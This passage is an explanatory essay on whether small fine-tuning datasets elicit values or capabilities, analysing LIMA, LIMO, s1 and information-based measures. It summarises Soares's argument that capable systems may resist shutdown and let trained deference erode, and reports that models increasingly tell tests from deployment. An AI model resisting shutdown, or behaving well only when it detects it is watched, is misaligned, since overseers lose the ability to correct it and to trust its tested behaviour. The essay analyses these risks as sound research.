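# Eliciting values and eliciting capabilities: what still sets them apart when reasoning is also cheap to fine-tune

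## The claim about cheap values and the reply to it

Large language models are the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build them in two broad stages. The first, which is long and expensive, trains the model to predict text, and the second, which is much shorter, turns it into an assistant. Since 2023 researchers have disagreed about how much the second stage adds. The disagreement matters for AI safety because about a thousand examples can make a model helpful, polite and mostly unwilling to assist with harm. Some observers took this as a sign that good values take unusually little training to instil. In 2025 researchers used datasets of similar size to draw out skill in competition mathematics as well. If values still differ from skills in a way that matters for safety, the difference must therefore be something other than the number of examples needed.

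### The two stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and has to predict what comes next. Each error leads to a small adjustment of its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts. The result is called a base model, which is a language model that has had no training beyond pretraining.

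Predicting text well requires a good deal of other knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives two examples. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs the procedure for long multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, it needs some understanding of what each of them wants. The base model tested in the paper had David write a lukewarm reference. A single training objective therefore yields both arithmetic and a working understanding of human motives.

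Post-training covers everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply requests and the responses they want, and training makes such responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more frequent. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when the scores reflect people's preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can mark each answer right or wrong, as it often can in mathematics and coding.

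Some of the assistant's behavior is already present in the base model before fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues point to work from 2021 in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a new request. Given such a prompt, a base model will answer the request as the assistant in the samples would, with no change to its parameters.

### Elicitation and acquisition

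Elicitation means making a model reliably do what it could already do, without adding much new information. Acquisition is training that gives a model an ability or disposition it could not previously show within a feasible number of attempts.

Much here depends on what counts as "feasible". A language model gives almost every string some probability, so "could produce in principle" excludes very little. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore draw the boundary around what they call accessible support, the behaviours a model can produce in practice on a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Elicitation shifts probabilities within that set, while "capability creation", their term for acquisition, enlarges it.

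One common measure of reach is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts looks incapable on a single try, but its chance of at least one success in 500 tries is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%.

Training can turn such rare successes into habits, and the change can look like the birth of a new skill. Much reinforcement learning rewards good answers while penalising drift away from the base model. Let a and b be two possible answers, p their probabilities under the base model, q their probabilities after ideal training, R the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Then, as Li and Liu derive,

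log(q(a)/q(b)) = log(p(a)/p(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β

A base model might give the right answer once in a thousand tries and a wrong one the rest of the time. With a reward of 1 for the right answer, 0 for the wrong one, and β at 0.1, the trained model would give the right answer about 96% of the time. If the base model gave it only once in a billion tries, the same training would raise that to only about one in 45,000. Real training does worse than this with very rare answers, because the equation describes an ideal end point and a training run cannot reinforce an answer that never appears among its samples.

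The base model's ceiling is the best performance that elicitation alone can get from a given base model. A better-pretrained model may have a higher ceiling. The ceiling is also not a sharp line. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) separately measures whether sampling from the model produces complete solutions and whether the model can carry out each component step when it does not have to combine them. If both hold, training amplifies what the model can already do. If neither holds, the model must first learn the steps. In the middle case, the model can carry out every step but cannot combine them. Qu studied this case with artificial tasks and three small models. Models that executed every step reliably could still fail to improve under reinforcement learning when no complete solution ever appeared in the samples, but a modest amount of supervised practice in combining the steps made large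 gains possible. One could reasonably call such a gain either elicitation or acquisition, and Qu treats both measurements as continuous.

Neither the training method nor the number of examples is enough to tell elicitation from acquisition. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger system can pass on behaviour the base model would never have produced, as Li and Liu stress, while reinforcement learning may only amplify old behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a leading model, so a small dataset does not rule out some transfer from that model. Scores taken before training do not help much either, because a latent ability and an absent one can start from the same score, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable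 Predictors*.

### Two claims about what training reaches

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known thesis in this debate, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA*. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write in many styles, including that of a helpful expert, and post-training mostly selects which one it uses. They reasoned that, if the hypothesis holds, a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment. They tried 1,000 and judged that the results strongly supported the hypothesis.

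"Alignment" in that passage means fitting a model to tasks and to users' preferences. In AI safety, the word usually means that a system's aims agree with what people want from it, which is a much more demanding condition. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to keep the two meanings separate. They also complain that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Without definitions, supporters could cite quite different kinds of evidence (few examples, few altered parameters, or a well-designed prompt), while critics took the hypothesis to predict that performance should level off early, and showed that on many tasks it does not. The hypothesis was originally about format, and it became a premise about values only when readers took a model's considerate answers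 as a sign that its aims were considerate too.

These readers hoped to answer an older claim by Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He expects that at some point an AI system will begin to work well in domains far beyond its training, but that its good behaviour will not carry over to them. He calls this moment a "sharp left turn".

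Soares argues that many training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because one simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the same arithmetic underlies every count of apples. Good capabilities are therefore an attractor, meaning that systems tend to move towards them from many starting points. The attractor does not determine what a system is trying to achieve, and Soares sees no similarly strong force pulling its goals towards what the developers want. He adds that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, so its growing competence works against any trained habit of deference. His main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction and gave humans hunger and sexual desire, but when humans became able to reason about reproductive fitness, they did not adopt it as their aim and instead invented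 condoms. Soares grants that human developers are better placed than natural selection was, because they can foresee the problem and change the training.

A model that behaves well on all sorts of requests after training on few examples looks like a counterexample, because its good behaviour seems to generalise. Some writers even argue that the ability to judge outcomes generalises more easily than the ability to bring them about. But Soares had already told a story that begins this way. A fictional company, OpenMind, trains its systems to pursue objectives given in plain English, accept shutdown and answer moral dilemmas correctly. Its staff find all of this easy and conclude that they got lucky. The systems fail later, after their abilities have generalised beyond the training environments.

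So ease of training cannot refute Soares, since he expects it too, but it does not support him either. His view is also hard to test in advance, which is a weakness, and he concedes that people who doubt it now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late. Evidence that could persuade both sides has to come from off-distribution cases, meaning situations that differ systematically from those in the training data.

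### The argument in steps

With the terms in place, the dispute over cheapness goes as follows.

1. A small set of examples is enough to make a base model behave helpfully and decline many harmful requests.
2. Values are therefore cheap to instil, and the worry that alignment lags behind capabilities loses force.
3. A small set of examples is also enough to draw out advanced reasoning: Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used 817 worked solutions to competition-level mathematics problems.
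4. Cheapness is therefore no mark of values in particular, and it cannot show that they are easier to instil than skills.
5. The reply is that human text contains human values in abundance and does not contain superhuman skills. Elicitation can bring out the values people want a system to have, but it can raise skill only as far as the base model's ceiling. Whatever lies above has to be acquired, presumably at greater cost.

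The reply's conclusion is narrower than step 2's. Arguments from elicitation would favour alignment only up to the level the base model already supports. Above that level, they would give no reason to expect values to keep up with skills that come from other kinds of training.

Ye and colleagues supply part of the reply. They propose that the number of examples needed depends on how completely pretraining has encoded the relevant knowledge, not on how hard the task is. They suggest that ordinary text was sufficient for conversation because it is full of social interaction, while mathematics required models pretrained on far more mathematical material. If they are right, fine-tuning in both cases mostly elicited what the base model had already learned. The reply adds a difference in the targets, since developers want values that people already hold and have written about at length, but skills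 that may exceed anything a person has written down.

The argument is weakest where it moves from behaviour in tests (step 1) to values (step 2).

### Knowing, showing and holding a value

A car mechanic who understands honest dealing knows that customers object to paying for repairs they don't need, and can tell which repairs those are. A crooked mechanic knows this just as well, and needs to in order to overcharge without getting caught. A mechanic shows honesty when the garage sends a test customer with one worn brake pad and the quote lists only that. A mechanic holds honesty as a value if the quote stays honest when business is slow, the mechanic is on commission, the owner is away and the customer knows nothing about cars.

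A language model knows a value if it represents what people care about. It shows the value if it acts on it in tests, such as the 30 sensitive prompts on which Zhou and colleagues checked their model. It holds the value if it still acts on it when circumstances and incentives change. Soares said in advance that a model answering moral questions as well as it answers other questions would be "not much evidence either way" about how hard alignment is. His dispute with the optimists is about whether models will hold values, which is also the sense that matters most if capable systems are to act with little supervision.

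Good conduct in tests is better evidence, as long as the system being tested cannot tell that it is in a test. There is some doubt that current systems meet this condition because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models had more commonly distinguished test settings from real deployment over the preceding year.

Performance is stronger evidence of a skill than of a value. A correct proof is correct whatever produced it, so a model that keeps finding proofs for new problems more or less has the skill. A mechanic who keeps giving honest quotes, however, may be honest or may just be afraid of inspections. Still, Qu warns that a model can reach right answers from memory, through contaminated test data or by a shortcut, in which case the score overstates the skill.

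### Four differences that might survive

If the number of examples does not distinguish values from skills, four other things might. Each needs to be tested with experiments on both.

The reply in step 5 assumes that good values are within the base model's reach and that superhuman skills are not. Both assumptions need checking. A base model's training data describes selfish conduct as well as decent conduct, and it describes no one facing some of the choices that a very capable system would face. The middle case in Qu's scheme also allows for the possibility that training combines known parts of skills into something that nobody wrote down.

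A second possible difference is how much the examples leave open. Donoway and colleagues use a toy model to explain why one example can have such a large effect. In the model, a learner has 1,024 candidate rules and no reason to prefer any of them, so an example that fits only one rule removes all ten bits of uncertainty. They suggest that elicitation may work like this, with the competence already present and the example merely indicating which competence to apply. This explanation requires the example to fit only one rule. A value profile is a set of priorities that would produce a given pattern of behaviour. The mechanic's honest quote fits at least two profiles, conscience and fear of inspection, which would lead to different behaviour once the inspections stopped. Do a thousand examples of good behaviour single out one value profile, and do a thousand worked solutions single out one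 way of reasoning?

Errors in skill and errors in values may also differ in how they get noticed. A program with a faulty step crashes or returns the wrong number, and RLVR uses that kind of feedback, but a dishonest quote may earn more money. It remains an open question how far real-world consequences correct errors in values, and whether they really correct errors in skill outside domains where a program can check the answer.

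The last question is whether a value drawn out by a small dataset survives later rounds of training, and whether a skill drawn out with as little data survives them any better. Developers rarely stop after one round of post-training. They may train a model to be considerate, then train it heavily on mathematics and code, then update it again after release.

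## A thousand examples for conversation, a thousand for mathematics

Much of the case that values can be elicited with little fine-tuning goes back to LIMA, a model that Zhou and colleagues made in 2023 from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model. They used supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and no reinforcement learning. Four hundred of the examples came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. The whole set came to about 750,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

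They then gave 300 new prompts to LIMA and five other systems, and showed crowd workers two responses at a time. The workers rated LIMA's response as better or about equal in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, then the strongest model available, and in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback. These figures include ties, so LIMA won less often than they suggest. LIMA also tended to do better than a model of the same size the researchers had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

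Of 50 responses the researchers graded themselves, 44 did what the prompt required and half were excellent. On 20 prompts of a kind absent from the training examples, such as a request for a stand-up routine, four responses failed and nine were excellent, so the helpful manner carried over to new tasks fairly well. LIMA did worse in conversation, where 15 of its 42 turns failed, because it had trained only on single questions and answers. After the researchers added 30 sample dialogues and trained again from the base model, only one turn in 46 failed. Yet when they gave a smaller model up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, its responses did not improve.

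### Style and values in the LIMA tests

The comparison with other systems barely measured values. The workers had to imagine that they needed help with a question and choose the answer that satisfied them better. In the experiments on the amount and quality of data, ChatGPT graded responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the description of the top grade called for headings, bullet points or numbered lists. An honest answer in one long paragraph could therefore score lower than a less honest one with tidier formatting.

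The training data also emphasized style. Zhou and colleagues discarded Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person, and many of their own answers acknowledged the question before answering it. But style and values overlap somewhat here. The researchers were wary of popular Reddit answers because users often vote for witty or sarcastic replies over informative ones, and preferring patient help to a joke at the questioner's expense is partly a preference about how to treat people.

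Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with harmful requests. The researchers answered each with a partial or full refusal and explained why. They then tested LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts and judged 24 of its responses safe. LIMA responded safely to six of the ten malicious prompts in that set. With so few prompts, that result is compatible with a true rate of safe responses anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

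One user asked how to get a colleague to leave his girlfriend, and LIMA replied that it was unethical to try to break up a happy couple. Another user, tired of a neighbour's barking dog, planned to slip something into its food and asked what would "look natural". LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for the dose. Zhou and colleagues observed that unsafe responses were more likely when the malicious intent was implicit. The user had presented the plan as a way to help the dog sleep, but a considerate person could have seen the problem from the prompt. These responses are roughly what one would expect if LIMA had learned what a harmful request usually looks like but had not learned to care much about who gets harmed. A well-meaning but rather obtuse model would respond the same way, and two examples cannot settle which explanation is right.

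The results also don't show how much the 13 examples contributed. The researchers reported no version of LIMA trained without them, so some of the safe behaviour may have come from the other 987 examples or from moral advice in the pretraining data. None of the 30 prompts gave LIMA anything to gain by behaving badly, so its responses provide very little evidence about any values it held.

### From conversation to competition problems

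In 2025, Ye and colleagues, including Pengfei Liu, who had also worked on LIMA, applied the idea to mathematics with a model called LIMO. They started with tens of millions of problems and used other models to filter them. A small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, attempted each problem, and the researchers discarded any that it solved within four attempts. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then tried each remaining problem 32 times. The researchers kept the 2,125 problems that it solved only one to three times, which were near the limit of what that model could do.

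LIMO's solutions came from three reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Each model produced several solutions per problem. The researchers scored every solution on its length (30% of the score), checking words such as "verify" (20%), tentative words such as "perhaps" (25%) and connectives such as "therefore" (25%). They kept the highest-scoring solution to each problem, then selected the 800 highest-scoring problem-solution pairs. The score doesn't measure the mathematics itself, so "quality" in LIMO is largely a style of writing, as it was in LIMA. The style does seem to matter. When the researchers took 500 problems with several correct solutions each and sorted the solutions into five levels by score, training on each higher level gave a better model.

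They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested it mainly on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 questions for strong secondary-school students, and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems of varying difficulty. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 16.5% on AIME and 79.4% on MATH500. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, they used 817 problems and reported scores of 57.1% and 94.8%. In a revision that July, they used a new dataset of 800 problems and a new model, and reported 63.3% and 95.6%.

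The best-known claim about how far the skill generalises needs some unpacking. The first version gave an average improvement of 40.5 percentage points over ten benchmarks, and the revision gives 45.8. Both numbers are the gap between LIMO and the same starting model after fine-tuning on 100,000 problems from a public dataset called NuminaMath, and that fine-tuning had made the model worse than it was before. Measured from the starting model, the average gain in the revision is 28.2 points. Three of the ten benchmarks also resemble the training data closely enough that Ye and colleagues class them as in-domain. The other seven are the off-distribution tests, with these results (percentage correct):

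| Test | Content | Starting model | After NuminaMath (100,000) | After LIMO (800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad problems | 45.3 | 36.7 | 67.6 |
| CHMath | Chinese high-school league, 2024 | 27.3 | 11.2 | 84.2 |
| Gaokao | Chinese college entrance exam, 2024 | 72.1 | 49.4 | 91.1 |
| Kaoyan | Chinese graduate-school entrance exams | 48.2 | 32.7 | 83.9 |
| GradeSchool | Elementary mathematics in Chinese | 56.7 | 36.2 | 76.2 |
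| Minerva | Undergraduate science and mathematics | 41.2 | 24.6 | 52.2 |
| GPQA | PhD-level science | 48.0 | 25.8 | 70.7 |

The average over these seven tests rose from 48.4% to 75.1%, nearly as large a gain as on all ten. Some of the tests are closer to the training data than they look, because the training problems came from a pool that included Chinese school and university exercises. GPQA is further away, since it covers biology, chemistry and physics, and its score still rose by almost 23 points. But every test uses questions with known answers. LIMO's skill carried over when the subject and the language changed, but that is a smaller change than those needed to tell whether a model holds a value or only shows it.

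The AIME score may also be inflated. In a later update, Ye and colleagues reported that the first LIMO model scored 44.6% on the 2025 exam, against 57.1% on the 2024 exam. They had removed overlaps between their own training problems and the tests, but the 2024 questions could still have been in Qwen's pretraining data. Huang and Guo (2025), in *Input-Time Scaling*, report gaps of 10 to 20 points between the two exams for comparable models and consider partial leakage the simplest explanation. Even the lower score is well above the starting model's 16.5% on the 2024 exam.

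At almost the same time, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 1,000 examples selected differently. They collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini Flash Thinking, a reasoning model from Google, write a solution to each. They removed badly formatted questions and questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer, then sampled from 50 subject areas with a bias towards long solutions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500 and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA. Small differences on the AIME mean little, because one question is worth 3.3 points and the two teams give quite different scores for the same starting model, 16.5% and 26.7%.

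An automated grader judged only 53.6% of s1's 1,000 solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues knowingly kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. A model can hardly learn much new mathematics from examples that are wrong almost half the time, but it can learn to work at length, try alternatives and check itself. The researchers suggested that pretraining had already given the model the ability to reason and that their examples "just" activated it, and they compared this to the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the same experiment, is less tentative and treats the result as revealing a capability latent in the pretrained weights.

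### Two conditions for cheap elicitation

Ye and colleagues say that elicitation with few examples requires the model to have room to reason at length before it answers, as well as knowledge from pretraining. The examples then serve as templates for that reasoning.

To test the condition about knowledge, they fine-tuned an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 800 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as LIMO's starting model but was trained on poorer mathematical and programming data. It scored 9.2% on AIME and about 65% on MATH500, against LIMO's 63.3% and 95.6%. Model size also mattered. With the same examples, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 2.5% on AIME, and one with 72 billion scored 68.3%. These results fit the idea that fine-tuning can only draw on what the model already has. They do not isolate the effect of pretraining, because both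 32-billion-parameter models had already had post-training, which Alibaba may also have improved between the two generations.

The best evidence about room to reason comes from s1, in which Muennighoff and colleagues controlled how long their model worked on a problem. When it was about to stop, they could block the marker that ends its working and insert "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then reread the question after the insertion and found the third. On AIME, this raised the score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more questions out of 30. The gains levelled off after about six insertions, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. The starting model could not catch up even with a majority vote over up to 64 answers per question. But a vote picks the most common answer, so it would miss a correct one that appeared only once or twice.

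LIMA had no equivalent of the second condition. It answered straight away, and its examples only had to show it what a helpful assistant's answer looks like. If Ye and colleagues are right, a small set of examples could not elicit mathematical ability until models had both richer pretraining and the ability to make use of long working.

### Who paid for the examples

One can fairly object that LIMO needed so few examples only because others had already done most of the training. LIMA started from a base model, while LIMO and s1 started from a model that already followed instructions. Pretraining had also come to include much more mathematics. Ye and colleagues themselves point out that Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in all, whereas Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone. DeepSeek R1, one of the three models that wrote LIMO's solutions, needed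 reinforcement learning with millions of samples, as Muennighoff and colleagues note.

A thousand examples can mean very different amounts of text. A LIMO solution can run to just under 16,384 tokens, so the 800 solutions together could be up to 17 times as long as the whole LIMA dataset. LIMA's examples also took more work than their number suggests, since the best answers on Stack Exchange draw on a great deal of unpaid expert effort. Zhou and colleagues warned that writing good examples took considerable mental effort and was hard to scale up.

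A more serious objection is that LIMO and s1 may be partly acquisition, because stronger models wrote the solutions they were trained on. The s1 model scored 56.7% on AIME, close to the 60.0% of its teacher, Gemini. The choice of teacher also made a large difference. Muennighoff and colleagues later released s1.1, which replaced Gemini's solutions with DeepSeek R1's. In a table compiled by Huang and Guo, s1 scores 36.0% on the 2024 AIME and s1.1 scores 64.7%. That s1 score is well below the one Muennighoff and colleagues reported, which suggests these measurements are unstable, but a gap of almost 29 points within one table is hard to dismiss.

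Other results are difficult to explain if the examples work mainly by passing on mathematics. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 of Gemini's solutions, the model scored 53.3% on AIME, one question more than with the selected 1,000. If the model had been learning missing mathematics from the solutions, it should have learned much more from 59 times as many. LIMO similarly got most of its improvement from its first 400 examples, scoring 57.5% on AIME with those and 69.6% with 2,000. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the same starting model on 114,000 examples with solutions from DeepSeek R1, and it averaged 58.3% over the ten benchmarks, against 78.1% for LIMO.

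Both readings are probably partly true. A few hundred long solutions can show a model how a better reasoner works through a problem, and that is information from the teacher even if the model already contained all the mathematics. Training on a stronger model's output, called distillation, can also widen the range of problems a model can solve at all. A cleaner experiment would train the Qwen model on its own correct solutions and measure how much of the gain remained. Neither team reported such an experiment, so we don't know how much of the result was elicitation.

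### How much the filtering matters

If 1,000 examples are enough only when they are carefully selected, the work of selecting them should be counted too. Muennighoff and colleagues found that selection mattered. Their model scored 50.0% on AIME when trained on the selected set, 36.7% with 1,000 of Gemini's solutions chosen at random, and 26.7% with 1,000 chosen only for variety. On the larger tests the differences were smaller and less certain. On GPQA, random selection scored 5.6 points lower than careful selection, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher.

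Huang and Guo, two independent researchers, reached nearly the opposite conclusion later in 2025. They drew 1,000 mathematics examples at random from OpenThoughts, a public collection of more than a million, and checked only that each contained a marked final answer. They took the same Qwen model that LIMO used and trained it separately on these examples and on LIMO's. The model averaged 68.8% across AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and GPQA when trained on the random examples, and 61.6% when trained on LIMO's.

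They also tried putting a short character description before each question, sometimes one unrelated to the mathematics. When these descriptions appeared in both training and testing, the best average was 77.1% with the random examples and 69.1% with LIMO's. Training on 15,000 examples from the same collection gave results about 15% worse than training on 1,000. Their explanation is that tidy data makes it easy for a model to learn shortcuts, and noise prevents this. If smaller models cannot extract a general method from messy data, this would also fit their finding that LIMO's examples were as good or better for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

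The size of the effect is doubtful. Huang and Guo picked each dataset's best average from 16 combinations of training and testing conditions, using scores on the tests themselves, which tends to inflate the result. They describe the large models' scores as single attempts, but a single attempt at a 30-question exam cannot produce a score such as 61.00%, so the procedure apparently varied. It is safer to conclude that a capable model does not need LIMO's elaborate filtering than to conclude that rough data is better.

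Their result also doesn't answer the objection about stronger models. The solutions to the random examples came from QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model that also wrote some of LIMO's solutions. Together with the improvement from s1 to s1.1, this suggests that the source of the solutions matters at least as much as the choice of problems.

### Preferences and right answers

LIMO's 63.3% measures how accurately it answered AIME problems, while LIMA's 43% reflects which of two answers people preferred. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that keeps getting new problems right can do at least some of the mathematics, unless the answers leaked into its training data. Crowd workers judging LIMA agreed with each other 82% of the time, counting half credit when only one of them called a tie. That is fairly high for a matter of taste, but they could all have preferred an answer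 merely because it was pleasant to read. LIMO is therefore better evidence that a small dataset can bring out a skill than LIMA is that one can bring out a value.

Even allowing for this difference in measurement, the small size of LIMA's dataset does not show that values are easier to instil than skills. A small dataset was also enough for competition mathematics, at least with a well-prepared model and solutions from a stronger one.

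## How much information elicitation adds

About a thousand examples were enough for both LIMA and LIMO, but LIMO's could be far longer, so the number of examples is a poor measure of how much information elicitation adds. Their length is also a poor measure, because the model may already have been able to predict most of what an example contains.

Donoway and colleagues measure the contents in bits. Imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, and Alice wants to send Bob the answers. If the model gives the right answer a probability of one half, a good code needs one bit to send it. If the model gives it one chance in 1,000, the code needs about ten bits. After each answer Alice and Bob both train their copies on it, so later answers usually cost less. Subtract what it would cost to send the same number of fresh answers with the finished model,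 and the remainder is what training has added, the excess description length (EDL):

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ just before the model trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the average loss of the finished model, θ*, on new answers.

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 answers. The first 20 take one bit each to encode and the other 980 take a tenth of a bit each, for a total of 118 bits. The finished model would encode 1,000 new answers at a tenth of a bit each, or 100 bits, so training has added 18 bits. If the answers were coin flips, training would have added nothing, however well the model memorised them, because each new flip would still take a full bit to encode.

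A small dataset can also be almost entirely new to the model. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained the base model Llama-3-8B on questions and answers about 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended, a tenth as many examples as LIMA used. The model answered 8 of the 100 questions correctly before this training and 65 after. It could hardly have known most of these answers already, so nearly all of the gain was acquisition.

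### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count something else, the length of a computer program. In their definition a task T has four parts: the possible inputs, the possible outputs, a probability for each input, and a scoring function that gives every pair of input and output a number. For school mathematics, the function might give 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

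C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solved 90% of school word problems from scratch would have to parse English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. It could be much shorter if it had the use of a language model. Write θ for the model's weights (its parameters) and P_θ for a program with access to them. The complexity of the task given the model is then

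C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

and the information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many tasks of practical interest, C(T_δ) is high but C(T_δ | θ) is low. The measure C comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Vergara-Browne and colleagues extend it to a distribution of inputs and to answers that are only mostly right.

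No general procedure can find the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper bound on its length, so the researchers looked for short ones. They counted the Python script and any data it carried toward the length, but not the model or the standard software libraries. They built the programs in three ways, one for each kind of evidence that people had offered for the hypothesis.

- **Compressed data.** The program contains a set of training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before it answers anything. The model itself compresses the examples, so text that it finds predictable takes up very little space.
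- **Adapter weights.** The program contains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, and attaches them to the unchanged model.
- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt, made of a few worked examples and sometimes a description of the task, and puts it before every question.

Only the finished program counts towards the length, so the researchers could train an adapter on 395,000 mathematics examples and count just the adapter. A low complexity therefore means that little information has to be added to the model, regardless of how much work went into finding it. The other term, C(T_δ), is even harder to estimate, because that would require a good short program that uses no pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore report no values for I(T_δ; θ).

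### Half a kilobyte of mathematics

The experiments used three openly documented models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, all taken at the end of the first stage of pretraining. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school math word problems; English-to-French translation; and IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys rules such as "use only lowercase".

Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest Olmo3 model to 72.2%. The scripts alone took up between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, so ordinary Python code must have made up nearly half of that program, if not more. For translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. The best results on IFEval required a larger program, at a little over 1.25 megabytes. Prompts gave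 the shortest programs, compressed data did best at medium lengths, and adapters gave the longest and most accurate programs.

Further gains in accuracy take much more information near the top of the range. The largest model reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a 151-kilobyte program, about the size of an ordinary photograph. That program contains about 275 times as much information as the 4,358-bit one and scores six percentage points higher. Even the longest programs did not score much higher than that.

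Reinforcement learning may need even less. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank an adapter to 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes. They froze the model, found the main directions in each of its weight matrices, and trained only these numbers, which adjust all of those directions together through fixed random matrices. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% after reinforcement learning on GSM8K, compared with 83% after supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters. In general, supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

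They explain the difference by how much information a model has to absorb under each method. If a program marks four sampled answers right or wrong, the model gets at most four bits of useful information from that problem. A written solution contains far more information, but most of it is incidental wording, and supervised fine-tuning can't separate the parts that matter from the rest.

Morris and colleagues give the starting score for their headline result as 76% in the text but 88.2% in the results table, where 76.0% belongs to a smaller model. Training 13 parameters therefore added either about 15 points or fewer than four. The harder tests are more informative. The average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters trained, to 53.2% with 196, and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and Llama models needed roughly ten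 times as many parameters for the same effect. The starting model had also already learned to follow instructions. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance towards longer answers.

### Where the information goes in post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated their measurements on models before pretraining, after it, and after post-training. Pretraining made good scores reachable. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo3's best GSM8K score was 1.1% with random parameters and 67.6% after pretraining, and reaching 67.6% took a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). The pretrained SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score, 58.4%. After post-training it reached 82.8%, and for the post-trained models, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits (just over a kilobyte) made little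 difference.

The 6.2-gigabyte figure probably reflects the search more than the model. It is almost exactly the size of SmolLM3's 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the winning program seems to have replaced all of them. The whole GSM8K training set took only about 30 million bits, so a program that contained the data and reran the training should in principle get the same result with under four megabytes. The drop after post-training is still large with the smaller number.

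This drop would also appear if the model had learned something entirely new in post-training, because the new information would by then be part of θ. It therefore doesn't prove that post-training only brings out what pretraining put in. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens, and for both models the data included training examples for GSM8K and IFEval, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge. The better evidence for elicitation is that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 model could already reach 67.6% with well under a megabyte of additions.

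### Reasoning improves slowly after style has settled

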